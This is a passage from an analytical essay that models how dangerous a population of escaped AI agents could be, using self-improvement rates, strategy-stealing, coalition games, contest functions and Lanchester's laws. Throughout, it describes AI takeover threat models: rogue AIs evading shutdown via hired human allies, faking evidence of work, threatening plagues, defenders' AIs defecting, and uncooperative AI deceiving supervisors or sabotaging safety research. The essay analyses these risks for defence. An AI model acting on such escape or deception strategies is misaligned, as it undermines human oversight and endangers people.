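Removing the population would be difficult because it has no central server to switch off, but defenders don't have to find every copy at once. As with a disease, the population shrinks if each captured device leads to fewer than one new capture, on average, before somebody cleans it. Stronger default passwords lower that number, and internet providers could look for television boxes that suddenly transfer gigabytes of data. Whether the population persists therefore depends on the defenders as well as on its models.

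A population like this would be hard to remove but, by itself, mostly a nuisance. It could flood websites with traffic, as ordinary networks of hijacked devices already do. It would be more dangerous if its models were good enough to help make a weapon, because the argument about single successes would then apply and slow thinking would matter less. It could also replace its models whenever someone published a better one that fit on the same devices, so a population that starts out harmless may not be harmless if it survives for five years.

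More powerful machines can run better models. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a prototype from the University of Toronto and other institutions that compromises computers and uses their graphics chips to run the AI that plans its next steps. A population of such AIs would have more compute per machine than one running on television boxes, but the owners of the more expensive hardware would also have more reason to notice that someone else was using it.

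### Improvement from any starting size

Autonomous AI research could let a population grow stronger without capturing another machine. If its agents work out how to run their model on half as much hardware, the same chips can support twice as many agents, who can then look for the next improvement. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The argument is that if each round makes the next one easier, a hundred agents will eventually reach the same level as a million. Starting size would then affect only the timing, and ability would be the only threshold that matters.

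But the timing matters a great deal when others are improving too. A simple formula for the pace of research is

pace = k × N^λ

where N is the number of equally capable researchers, k is a constant, and λ (lambda) describes how well the work divides among them. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many to double the pace. λ falls below 1 when researchers have to wait for each other's results or duplicate each other's work, as copies of a single model may be especially prone to do.

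If a rogue population has one-thousandth as many AI researchers as a leading laboratory, it works at (1/1,000)^λ of the laboratory's pace. That is 0.1% if λ = 1 and about 3% if λ = 0.5. The population would need 1,000 years in the first case, and about 32 in the second, to match one year of the laboratory's progress.

λ also determines how absolute the threshold is. If λ were zero, one researcher would progress as fast as a million, and only ability would matter. At λ = 1, the population's pace is proportional to its size relative to the laboratory. Lower values favour small populations, but even λ = 0.5 leaves this one hopelessly behind.

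Recursive self-improvement changes this less than one might expect. If the laboratory and the population start with the same software and neither gains chips, each improvement lets both run more researchers, but at any given level of software the population has a thousandth as many as the laboratory had at that level. Each stage therefore takes the population 32 times as long if λ = 0.5. An explosion that takes the laboratory one year takes the population 32 years, so the population finishes 31 years after its opponents. To catch up by acquiring chips, it would have to double its stock relative to the laboratory's about ten times.

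The formula also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. A new training method may look promising on paper but fail when someone trains a model with it. Anthropic argues that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which limit how many experiments people can run and how quickly. It expects that if AI took over the whole process, compute would determine the pace, along with how quickly AIs found ways to use it more efficiently. If experiments are the bottleneck, a population with a thousandth of the laboratory's compute would work at close to 0.1% of the laboratory's pace, even if λ were 0.5.

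Some research is cheap, however. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open AI safety problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. A modest rogue population might be able to afford that. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. That last limitation supports the compute objection, since a small population can find ideas cheaply but may be unable to check which of them work at scale.

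### Copying other people's advances

A rogue population can read published papers and download open-weight models that others have already paid to train, so it doesn't have to discover everything itself.

If half of the laboratory's advances become public immediately and the population can use all of them, the population's pace rises to at least 50% of the laboratory's. Its own research adds at most another three percentage points if λ = 0.5, so the value of λ now hardly matters. The table shows how long the population would take to reach a level of ability that the laboratory reaches in two years, assuming that the population's discoveries never duplicate the public ones.

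| Source of the population's advances | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Own research, λ = 1 | 2,000 years |
| Own research, λ = 0.5 | 63 years |
| Own research, λ = 0.5, plus half of the laboratory's advances | 3.8 years |
| All of the laboratory's advances, six months late | 2.5 years |

Published weights are far more useful to a small population than published training methods, because it needs only enough hardware to run the weights, whereas using a better method requires the compute to train a model.

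The ability to copy models weakens the case for treating autonomous research as a threshold. A population that can't do research could still reach a dangerous level of weapons ability by downloading a model six months after a laboratory reached that level. But copying alone can't put the population ahead of the people it copies from. To overtake them, it would have to do its own research faster than they do.

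### How much AI speeds up AI research

No laboratory had publicly reported full recursive self-improvement by early December 2026, but AI was doing much of the work of AI development. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter of that year, its typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

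Faster work by individuals doesn't speed up the whole laboratory by the same amount. Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. At Anthropic, for example, human review of code has become a new bottleneck.

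AI also still has difficulty choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models to suggest a better next step. An AI judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of cases where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A rogue population would have no human researchers to set its direction, so this weakness would hinder it more than it hinders a laboratory.

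Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of its progress. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

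The following month Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He also credited it for the faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but did not claim that the process ran on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

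The conflict is partly about words, because Kavukcuoglu seems to have used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps people build its successors, which is much less than Anthropic's definition requires. A company can also release models more often without making faster progress. Still, it is hard to see how AI could be a major factor in recent gains without significantly speeding up progress, unless progress would otherwise have slowed. The October account deserves more weight on pace because it rests on a measured trend, while the November one is an executive's judgement in an interview.

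### When rival laboratories improve too

A model either can or can't do the AI research needed to design a successor without help, regardless of how many chips its opponents have. The ability is absolute in that sense, but as a threshold for danger it is mostly relative. A model that can improve itself in a rogue population can also speed up a laboratory's research, and the laboratory probably had the model first. Both sides then pass the threshold, and the one with more chips pulls further ahead.

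The threshold remains absolute if the population only needs to reach some fixed level, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. But the defenders' faster progress gives them time to prepare. In the third row of the table, they gain the new ability 1.8 years before the population does, and they could use that time to develop vaccines and screen DNA orders.

A pause in AI development would also let a rogue population gain on the laboratories, because it would keep working. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but warns that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. A rogue population would be another such competitor. With a thousandth of a laboratory's researchers and λ = 0.5, it would gain only about 12 days' worth of the laboratory's normal progress during a one-year pause. If it started six months behind,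 the pause would have to last 16 years for it to catch up. With a tenth of the researchers, it would need 19 months.

The participants in the 2024 dispute also disagreed about this case. The critic expected that a world able to agree on a large slowdown could also agree to cut off most of the agents' access to compute. The participant who had defended ARA as a way to bound danger thought cutting them off completely might be harder than slowing the laboratories, and guessed that powerful rogue AIs would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. The examples suggest that a complete cutoff isn't necessary, because keeping the rogue population at a thousandth of a laboratory's size would be enough for a pause of several years, provided that nobody published better models for the agents to copy in the meantime.

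## The argument that danger depends on a share of the world's resources

A rogue population with 1% of the world's resources faces defenders with 99 times as much. If the defenders can do anything the population can do, at 99 times the scale, the population should end up with about 1% of the influence over the future. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out this argument in 2019, along with eleven ways it could fail. He was writing about unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, whether or not it has escaped. A rogue population could have harmless goals, but most dangerous ones would not.

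### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano takes the argument from Jessica Taylor, who proves a mathematical version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her games, each player chooses an action and the players then divide a fixed prize. The rules are symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap rewards. The rewards can depend on a fact about the world that no player knows.

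Suppose one of 100 players is the AI and the other 99 form a coalition. Each of the 99 can independently follow the same plan as the AI. By symmetry, all 100 players then expect the same reward, so the AI expects 1% of the prize and the coalition expects 99%. More generally, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize. It does this by dividing into k − 1 groups, each at least as large as the opposing side. The groups don't have to coordinate with each other, but each has to be as well organised internally as the opposing side.

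The guarantee is weaker when the majority doesn't divide evenly into groups of the right size. For example, suppose five players start with $2 each and choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group then pays $1 to everyone in the smaller group, and nobody pays if all five choose the same colour. If two allies choose different colours, the best the other three can do is split two and one, which leaves them with $5 of the $10, although they are 60% of the players. A well-coordinated population with 40% of the world's resources might therefore get more than its share, but one with 1% couldn't if the real contest were symmetric and the defenders knew its plan.

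Taylor's result is also about expected shares, so it covers both a population that is sure to get 1% of the future and one that has a 1% chance of getting all of it. The second is much more frightening. Which case is more realistic depends on how resources translate into victory, which economists describe with formulas called contest functions.

### What the argument assumes

The real world isn't a symmetric game, so Christiano has to assume that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one to gain a similar amount of influence. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. The influence must be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

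The name "strategy-stealing assumption" comes from game theory and is a little misleading, because nobody has to watch the AI and copy it. The assumption is only that an equally good strategy was available to the defenders from the start. One critic imagined a gunfighter who sees his opponent shoot first and decides too late to copy him, but under the assumption, he could have chosen an equally good strategy before the fight began. The defenders need to plan as well as the AI population does, which in practice means they need equally good AI.

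The whole argument has four premises:

1. Influence over the future comes from resources such as money, chips and land.
2. People can turn a given amount of resources into as much influence as the AI can.
3. The defenders actually use their resources for this purpose.
4. Neither side can destroy, or credibly threaten to destroy, what they are competing for.

If all four hold, the population's expected share of influence is R/(R + D), the same as its share of resources. Danger then rises smoothly with that share, without a jump at 1%, 10% or any other level. Setting a threshold s* therefore requires deciding how much expected influence people can tolerate losing.

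Christiano doesn't think the strategy-stealing assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from. Some readers of his list of failures concluded that the assumption was mostly false. Some of these failures only lower the relative threshold for danger, while others make a population's share of resources largely irrelevant.

### Advantages that multiply a small share

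If the population gets m times as much influence from each unit of resources as the defenders do, its expected share becomes mR/(mR + D). The threshold is still relative, but the population reaches it with fewer resources.

Christiano thinks the most important such advantage would arise if people could build powerful AI but couldn't align it. The defenders would then own 99% of the chips without being able to rely on the AI running on them. If they trusted a tenth of their AI capacity and left the rest idle, they would be using only 9.9% of the chips, and the population's 1% would make up about 9% of the capacity in use. It would be far worse if the untrustworthy AIs running on half of the defenders' chips changed sides, because the population's share would then jump from 1% to 50.5%.

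Even trustworthy AI may compete badly if people insist on making its decisions. A chess player who takes advice from a strong program but overrules it whenever he doesn't understand a move will probably lose to the same program playing alone. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has wider doubts about whether defensive AI would be enough.

Unaligned AIs may also coordinate better than people. If their goals are easy to state precisely, they can agree on a compromise and act as one, while 99 groups of people argue about what each should contribute. Christiano expects this to be a modest problem, because people with different final goals can still pool resources that are useful to all of them. The advantage is also limited by how much the AIs gain from acting as one. If it doubles what they get from each chip, their share rises only from 1% to 2%.

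Competing uses of resources could matter more. People care about many things besides their influence over the distant future, such as food, holidays and their children's schools. An AI might care about nothing else. Suppose the AI commits all of its 1% to gaining influence, while people commit a tenth of their 99%. The AI then has 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the committed resources, which Christiano rounds to 10%. The share rises quickly as people commit less:

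| Part of their resources that defenders commit | Population's share of committed resources |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and says the majority could recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers. He is right if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and leave it to grow as fast as the AI's, since the ratio of their savings to the AI's wealth stays at 9.9 to 1. But if people keep spending nine-tenths of each year's income, the advantage compounds. With a 20% annual return, an AI that reinvests everything grows its wealth by 20% a year, while people's wealth grows by 2%. An AI that started with 1% of all wealth would catch up in about 28 years.

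Separate advantages also multiply. Suppose people commit a tenth of their resources and can trust only half of the AI they commit, while the rogue population gets twice as much from each chip through better coordination. Then m is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, and a rogue population with 1% of the world's resources has about 29% of the expected influence. These factors are illustrative, but they show that a relative threshold stated in raw resources could be too high by a factor of ten or more.

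### Plagues, threats and recklessness

Other failures on Christiano's list depend less on how much the population owns. People are fragile in ways that software isn't. An unaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems people need, and the defenders' AI couldn't make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that AI could also be the more vulnerable side, because it depends on infrastructure of its own.

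He also counts susceptibility to persuasion as a kind of fragility. If the defenders' AI does whatever a certain official wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing what the official wants. People could protect themselves by refusing to talk to anyone outside a controlled setting, but few would accept that for long.

Threats could make influence independent of resources. Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The minority may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it would lose far more if it had to carry out the threat. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is, but a successful threat would give a group with 1% of the resources 50% of the influence, and might do the same for a group with 0.01%.

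A reckless population could also use methods that cautious people reject, such as a fast-growing technology that might kill everyone. Christiano thinks this matters less, because someone who tries to cause extinction is more likely to cause it than someone who risks it by accident. He acknowledges that this depends on current technology and could change.

All of these dangers depend on what a population can do. A population that can't make a plague, for example, can't credibly threaten to release one, however many chips it has. So the argument for a relative threshold works best for populations below the absolute threshold for weapons.

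### A majority can say no

Christiano points out that when the defenders are a large majority, they can often stop the rogue population instead of only matching it. Governments can require cloud companies to cut off rogue agents, banks can close their accounts, and police can seize their servers. The agents have no comparable way to expel everyone else from the economy.

Taylor also has a theorem showing that a minority's share of influence can be much smaller than its share of resources. She describes a game in which the prize goes to everyone who picks the same action as most of the other players. If there are 1,000 possible actions, a majority can secretly choose one at random and all take it. An outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly, so the majority can expect at least 99.9% of the prize even if it has only 51% of the players. This result holds only for some games.

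The majority in this game depends on secrecy, and Taylor cautions that a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. It may also be easier for a small coalition to hide. Governments can't cut off agents they haven't noticed, and a hidden population might plan a single devastating strike against unsuspecting defenders.

One of Christiano's critics thought that such a strike made the comparison misleading. The critic argued that because current technology favours the attacker, a group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory. The critic gave no calculation for that figure, so it deserves little weight. But the point about secrecy is a good one, because the defenders might have had an equally good strategy, such as searching for hidden agents and stockpiling vaccines, and not used it.

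### Winning by numbers

Christiano starts from a population with a small share of the world's resources, while Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs could come to hold a very large share without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, he supposes that someone builds an AI that can do roughly anything a person can do from a computer, but has no special genius for strategy or persuasion. He argues that it would be dangerous because its developer could run so many copies.

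Training a model usually takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Karnofsky borrows his figures from a report on "biological anchors" by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses comparisons with living brains to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. He assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computers that trained the model could then run it for

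10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 copy-seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the developer could use the same amount of computation to run about 300 million copies for a year.

That would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. It would equal about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. Karnofsky regards this number as only a starting point, since with more rented hardware and more efficient software there might soon be billions of AIs.

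People might respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky expects a large group of AIs to find ways around this, such as persuading or paying human allies to rent property and computers for them. The AIs could also stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing their assigned work. Keeping the number of AIs low wouldn't necessarily help, because it would leave a lot of idle hardware for any AI that escaped. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks."

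Karnofsky acknowledges that these are sketches of what might happen. His central claim is only that a group with human-like skills, comparable in number to humanity and determined to overthrow it, would be a serious threat, which is hard to deny. This is also a relative claim, since he holds that the danger depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

A rogue population's opponents would have AI too, which poses a difficulty for this argument. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and so keep each other in check. He replies that this wouldn't help if AIs everywhere had different goals from people and were willing to work together against humans. His argument therefore relies on the defenders' AIs changing sides, or at least refusing to help, because otherwise most of the 300 million copies would belong to the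 defenders.

### Which of Karnofsky's assumptions have dated

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak, so it could run about 20 of Karnofsky's AIs at 10^14 operations per second each. Running 300 million of them at once would take about 16 million H100-equivalents at peak speed, or about four-fifths of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. By the same calculation, a rogue population with 100,000 H100-equivalents could run about two million copies, and the owners of the other 19.9 million could run nearly 400 million.

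Karnofsky's figure for training looks too large for the AI that companies have been building. All the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need more than nine years at full speed to perform 10^30 operations. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* that newer techniques for teaching models to reason cut the initial training compute needed for a given level of performance about tenfold. If that were true of human-level AI, and each copy needed the same amount of compute to run, the 300 million copies would fall to 30 million. Models that reason at length also do more computation for each task. If each copy therefore needed ten times as much compute to run, the number would fall further, to three million.

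The date of 2036 rests on forecasts that now look too slow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective compute, which combines spending, hardware and better algorithms, grew 10.7 times a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6. Faster progress makes the danger more urgent, but on Karnofsky's assumptions it also makes the first wave of copies smaller, because an earlier arrival means a smaller training run.

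He also imagined that one system able to do almost any remote job would arrive all at once, and that the computers that trained it would then be free. Real models have become useful at different jobs at different times, and their developers keep their chips busy with research and paying customers. Agents that took over those chips would have to hide the loss of that work.

Later estimates of the number of copies vary widely, partly because they count different things. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) compared the number of tokens OpenAI's models could process in a day with the number a person effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. They got about seven million digital workers in one calculation and gave a figure of tens of millions in their summary, in both cases only for tasks that AI could already do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*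 predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

Karnofsky's conclusion that a leading developer could run millions of AI workers has therefore proved more accurate than his inputs. But all of these counts are for a company with an enormous number of chips, and a rogue population would probably have far fewer.

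### A model of AI labour that turns uncooperative

Both arguments depend largely on whether the defenders' AIs would stay loyal. In 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a mathematical model relevant to this question. The model covers the AI labour that builds the next generation of AI, mostly inside companies. It does not cover escaped agents, so its results can't be read as thresholds for a rogue population's share of the world's chips.

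The model divides this labour into a cooperative part and an uncooperative part. Uncooperative work includes deceiving supervisors or sabotaging safety research, and it tends to produce successors that do the same. Four processes determine its share:

- Cooperative AI accidentally produces some uncooperative AI, which EleutherAI calls leakage.
- Uncooperative AI reproduces itself, by shaping the training of its successors or just by passing on its traits.
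- People and cooperative AI find and fix bad behaviour.
- Uncooperative AI develops ways to evade detection, and AI systems become harder to monitor as they grow more complex.

To set a starting point, EleutherAI took an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% from company tests and monitoring. It guessed that developers detect half of all misbehaviour, which implies a true rate of 5%. On its central estimates, the uncooperative share then rises and settles at about 25%.

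The uncooperative share stops changing once it reaches a quarter of all AI labour. If AI labour totals 100 units, 75 are cooperative and 25 are not. The cooperative units leak at a rate of 6.2%, which adds about 4.7 units of uncooperative work to the 25 that reproduce themselves, making 29.7. Developers catch and fix about 19% of this, leaving 24. Some of the work they catch is lost altogether, so total output falls to 96 units, of which 24 is still a quarter.

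EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high-risk and calls the choice of that line somewhat arbitrary. There is a practical reason to draw one, because the model assumes that cooperative AI is much stronger. A larger uncooperative group might attack the cooperative one instead of merely hiding from it. The model doesn't cover that possibility, so its results become less informative above roughly 10%.

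The result is very sensitive to some of the inputs. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay at their central values:

| Change | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Uncooperative AI reproduces 3–4% more effectively | Full takeover |
| Leakage is less than half as high | Below 10% |
| Uncooperative AI reproduces over 30% less effectively | Below 10% |
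| Developers do about three times as much monitoring | Below 10% |
| Developers fix known problems about six times as fast | Below 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour can reproduce itself | About 1.5% |

A small change can tip the system into takeover because more uncooperative AI means more work on evasion and less on monitoring, so developers catch a smaller fraction and the uncooperative share grows further. Faster fixes have only a limited effect because developers can't fix what they haven't found. Even extremely fast fixes leave an uncooperative share of about 8%.

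When EleutherAI sampled many combinations of plausible inputs, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of them. Letting leakage and reproduction fluctuate randomly over time reduced this to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size of the swings. Fluctuations increase the danger because a temporary bad period can do lasting damage, while a good one adds little safety.

These figures are too uncertain to serve as forecasts. The model treats all of today's misbehaviour as able to reproduce itself. Hardly any of it can, but EleutherAI made this assumption because it expects that to change. The model also assumes that uncooperative AI reproduces as effectively as cooperative AI. EleutherAI bases this partly on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption and admits that the justification is weak. David Johnston, who built the model, writes in *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control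 to AI?* that he doesn't put much weight on its outputs as predictions. He is more hopeful that better measurements could turn something like it into a warning system.

EleutherAI's model is more useful for showing how a relative threshold could arise. In Christiano's argument, influence rises in proportion to resources, and no particular share is a threshold. In EleutherAI's model, the defenders' ability to find and correct bad behaviour depends on the size of their majority, so losing a modest share can weaken the defences that protect the rest. Something similar could happen with escaped agents if they got good enough at sabotaging the people looking for them, but estimating the share at which this would happen would require a different model and different measurements.

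Uncooperative AI inside the laboratories would also change the balance with a rogue population outside them. Suppose the population has 1% of the world's AI labour and a quarter of the defenders' 99% is uncooperative. If the defenders lose the use of that quarter, the population's share of the remaining labour rises to only 1.3%. If that quarter joined the population, their combined share would be almost 26%. The second outcome assumes that the uncooperative AIs would side with the population, but an AI that deceives its own developer doesn't necessarily want to help someone else's escaped agents.

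## How resources translate into the chance of winning a conflict

In many conflicts, a side's chance of winning differs from its share of the resources. An army with 1% of the soldiers on a battlefield has practically no chance, while a burglar with far less money than a bank spends on security sometimes gets in. The argument from shares instead treats a conflict like a lottery, in which holding 1% of the tickets gives a 1% chance of winning. Contest functions can describe all of these cases, because they give each side's chance of winning for any amounts of resources that the two sides commit. Whether the threshold for danger is absolute or relative depends largely on which contest function fits the conflict.

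### The ratio form

The economist Gordon Tullock used the best-known contest function in his work on lobbying. With R for the rogue population's resources and D for the defenders', the population's chance of winning is

p = kR^m / (kR^m + D^m)

Put another way, its odds of winning, p/(1 − p), are k × (R/D)^m. Only the ratio of R to D matters, so if both sides double their resources, the odds stay the same.

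The number k measures how effective the population's resources are. If m = 1 and k = 100, each rogue chip does as much as 100 of the defenders' chips. (The previous section used m for this multiplier, but from here on m means something else.) For other values of m, each rogue chip does as much as k^(1/m) of the defenders' chips, so when m = 2, a k of 100 makes each rogue chip only ten times as effective.

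The exponent m measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects the odds of winning. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) calls it the mass effect parameter. If k = 1, a side with twice its opponent's resources has odds of 1.4 to 1 at m = 0.5, 2 to 1 at m = 1 and 4 to 1 at m = 2. As m grows without limit, the chance that the side with more resources wins approaches 1.

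Another way to think about m is that it is lower when luck matters more. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe a contest in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. The more the random factor varies, the lower m is. They also describe a research race that leads to m = 1, in which companies run independent experiments and whoever gets the best single result wins. If a rogue population runs one of 100 equally promising experiments, it has a 1% chance of getting the best result, the same chance that Christiano's argument gives.

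Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, showed which assumptions lead to the ratio form. He assumed, among other things, that more effort always improves a side's chance, that this chance doesn't depend on who makes the effort, and that third parties don't affect a contest between two others. If doubling everyone's effort must also leave the odds unchanged, only the ratio form is possible. The assumption about third parties becomes a problem later, when there are several defenders.

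### From the formula to a threshold

If k = 1 and the population has 1% of all resources, R/D is 1/99, and the population's chance of winning could be 9% or 0.01%, depending on m. The table also shows the share of resources it needs for a given chance of winning.

| m | Chance of winning with a 1% share | Share needed for a 1% chance | Share needed for a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
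| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 9.1% | 25% |

The last two columns come from solving the formula for the population's share. If p* is the lowest chance of winning that counts as dangerous, the threshold is

s* = 1 / (1 + (k(1 − p*)/p*)^(1/m))

The three thresholds for a 10% chance of winning correspond to about 240,000, two million and five million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Greater effectiveness can lower these thresholds a great deal. With m = 1 and k = 100, the population needs only 0.11% of that total, or about 22,000 H100-equivalents.

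The value of m also determines how much skill can make up for small numbers. At m = 1, a population with a 1% share has a 10% chance of winning if each of its chips is 11 times as effective as a defender's. At m = 2, each chip must be 33 times as effective for the same chance.

### When resources stop mattering

At m = 0.1, a population with 1% of all resources has a 39% chance of winning. Losing 99% of those resources lowers its chance only to 28%. A population needs less than a hundredth of one H100 to have a 10% chance.

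As m approaches zero, p approaches k/(k + 1) regardless of R and D. The population is then dangerous if k is at least p*/(1 − p*), which is 1/9 when p* is 10%. This condition doesn't depend on either side's size, and in that sense it is consistent with the absolute view.

But it returns only in part, because k measures the rogue agents' effectiveness relative to the defenders'. If the defenders' agents become twice as good at finding intruders, k falls, even though the rogue agents are as capable as before.

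A value of m near zero is also hard to believe for an attempt to take over the world. It would mean that a population with two chips had a nearly even chance against everyone else. It is much more plausible that extra resources soon stop helping when the goal is to break into one neglected server or release one pathogen.

### When the difference matters instead of the ratio

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, asks whether two fighters against one have the same chance of winning as 2,000 against 1,000, or as 1,001 against 1,000. The ratio form treats two against one like 2,000 against 1,000. Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference form, treats it like 1,001 against 1,000. In this form the population's chance is

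p = 1 / (1 + e^(h(D − R)))

where h measures how much each unit of difference counts. Take h = 0.04, a value that Hirshleifer uses as an illustration. If the population has one unit and the defenders have 99, its chance is 1.9%. If both sides double, the gap grows from 98 units to 196 and the chance falls to 0.04%.

Under this formula, the threshold is a fixed gap between the population's resources and the defenders'. To have a 10% chance of winning, the population must come within about 55 units of the defenders. If the defenders have 99 units, the population needs 44, or 31% of the total. If the defenders have 198, it needs 143, or 42%. A population that keeps the same share of the world's chips therefore becomes less dangerous as the total stock grows, whereas under the ratio form it would stay equally dangerous.

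Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form suits an open battlefield where both sides have full information, while the difference form suits conflicts where there are refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Hunting for rogue agents on other people's computers seems much more like the second situation.

But under the difference form, a side with no resources still has some chance of winning. This makes no sense if p is the chance of taking over the world. It is more reasonable if p is a share of the prize, which Hirshleifer also allows, since a winner may not find it worthwhile to track down and seize everything. For example, a few agents might survive on forgotten servers.

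The weaker side may prefer not to fight. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units of effort, while the second commits none and still gets 6.7% of the prize. A small rogue population might likewise do better by lying low than by attacking.

### Lanchester's square law

Contest functions leave out the fighting itself. In 1916 Frederick Lanchester proposed equations for how two armies wear each other down. In his square law, each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of its enemies:

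dR/dt = −aD and dD/dt = −bR

Here a is the effectiveness of each defender and b is the effectiveness of each rogue agent. It follows that bR² − aD² stays constant throughout the battle, so the rogue population wins if bR² is greater than aD². A side's strength is therefore the effectiveness of each member multiplied by the square of the side's numbers.

This puts small forces at a severe disadvantage. If 100 rogue agents fight 1,000 equally effective defenders, the defenders eliminate all of them and lose only five of their own. Agents outnumbered 99 to 1 would each have to be 9,801 times as effective as a defender to match the opposing force.

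The square law assumes that fighters can see their enemies and concentrate on them. Lanchester's linear law covers fighters who can't, for example because their enemies are hiding. As Hwang explains, a side's losses then depend on its own numbers too, since a larger hidden force is easier to hit by chance. Both sides' loss rates are proportional to R × D, and bR − aD stays constant. The 100 agents destroy 100 defenders before they are all destroyed, and a population outnumbered 99 to one needs agents only 99 times as effective as the defenders to match them.

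If each rogue agent is 100 times as effective as a defender, the rogue population wins under the square law once it has 9.1% of the total forces, and under the linear law once it has just under 1%. Being able to hide therefore lowers the threshold about ninefold.

The stronger side always wins in Lanchester's equations, so the square law doesn't mean that m = 2. Hirshleifer instead treats the equations as the limit of the ratio form as m goes to infinity. Hwang considers this misleading, because the equations only approximate real combat, which involves chance. The approximation is good when the forces are large and unequal.

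Data from real battles give Lanchester's laws little support. An early study of Iwo Jima seemed to confirm the square law, but the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine separate tests that failed to establish it and had hardly more success with the linear law. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that a model of three successive square-law battles fitted data from the Korean War, but a model of three battles with constant casualties fitted them just as well.

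The reasoning about concentration may still hold for software. Defenders who have a list of rogue accounts can close all of them in an afternoon, but having 99 times as many computers helps them much less until they have that list.

### When both sides grow

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In the ratio form, the chance of winning stays the same if both investments grow by the same factor. But they argue that in many conflicts, growth first favours the attacker and later the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

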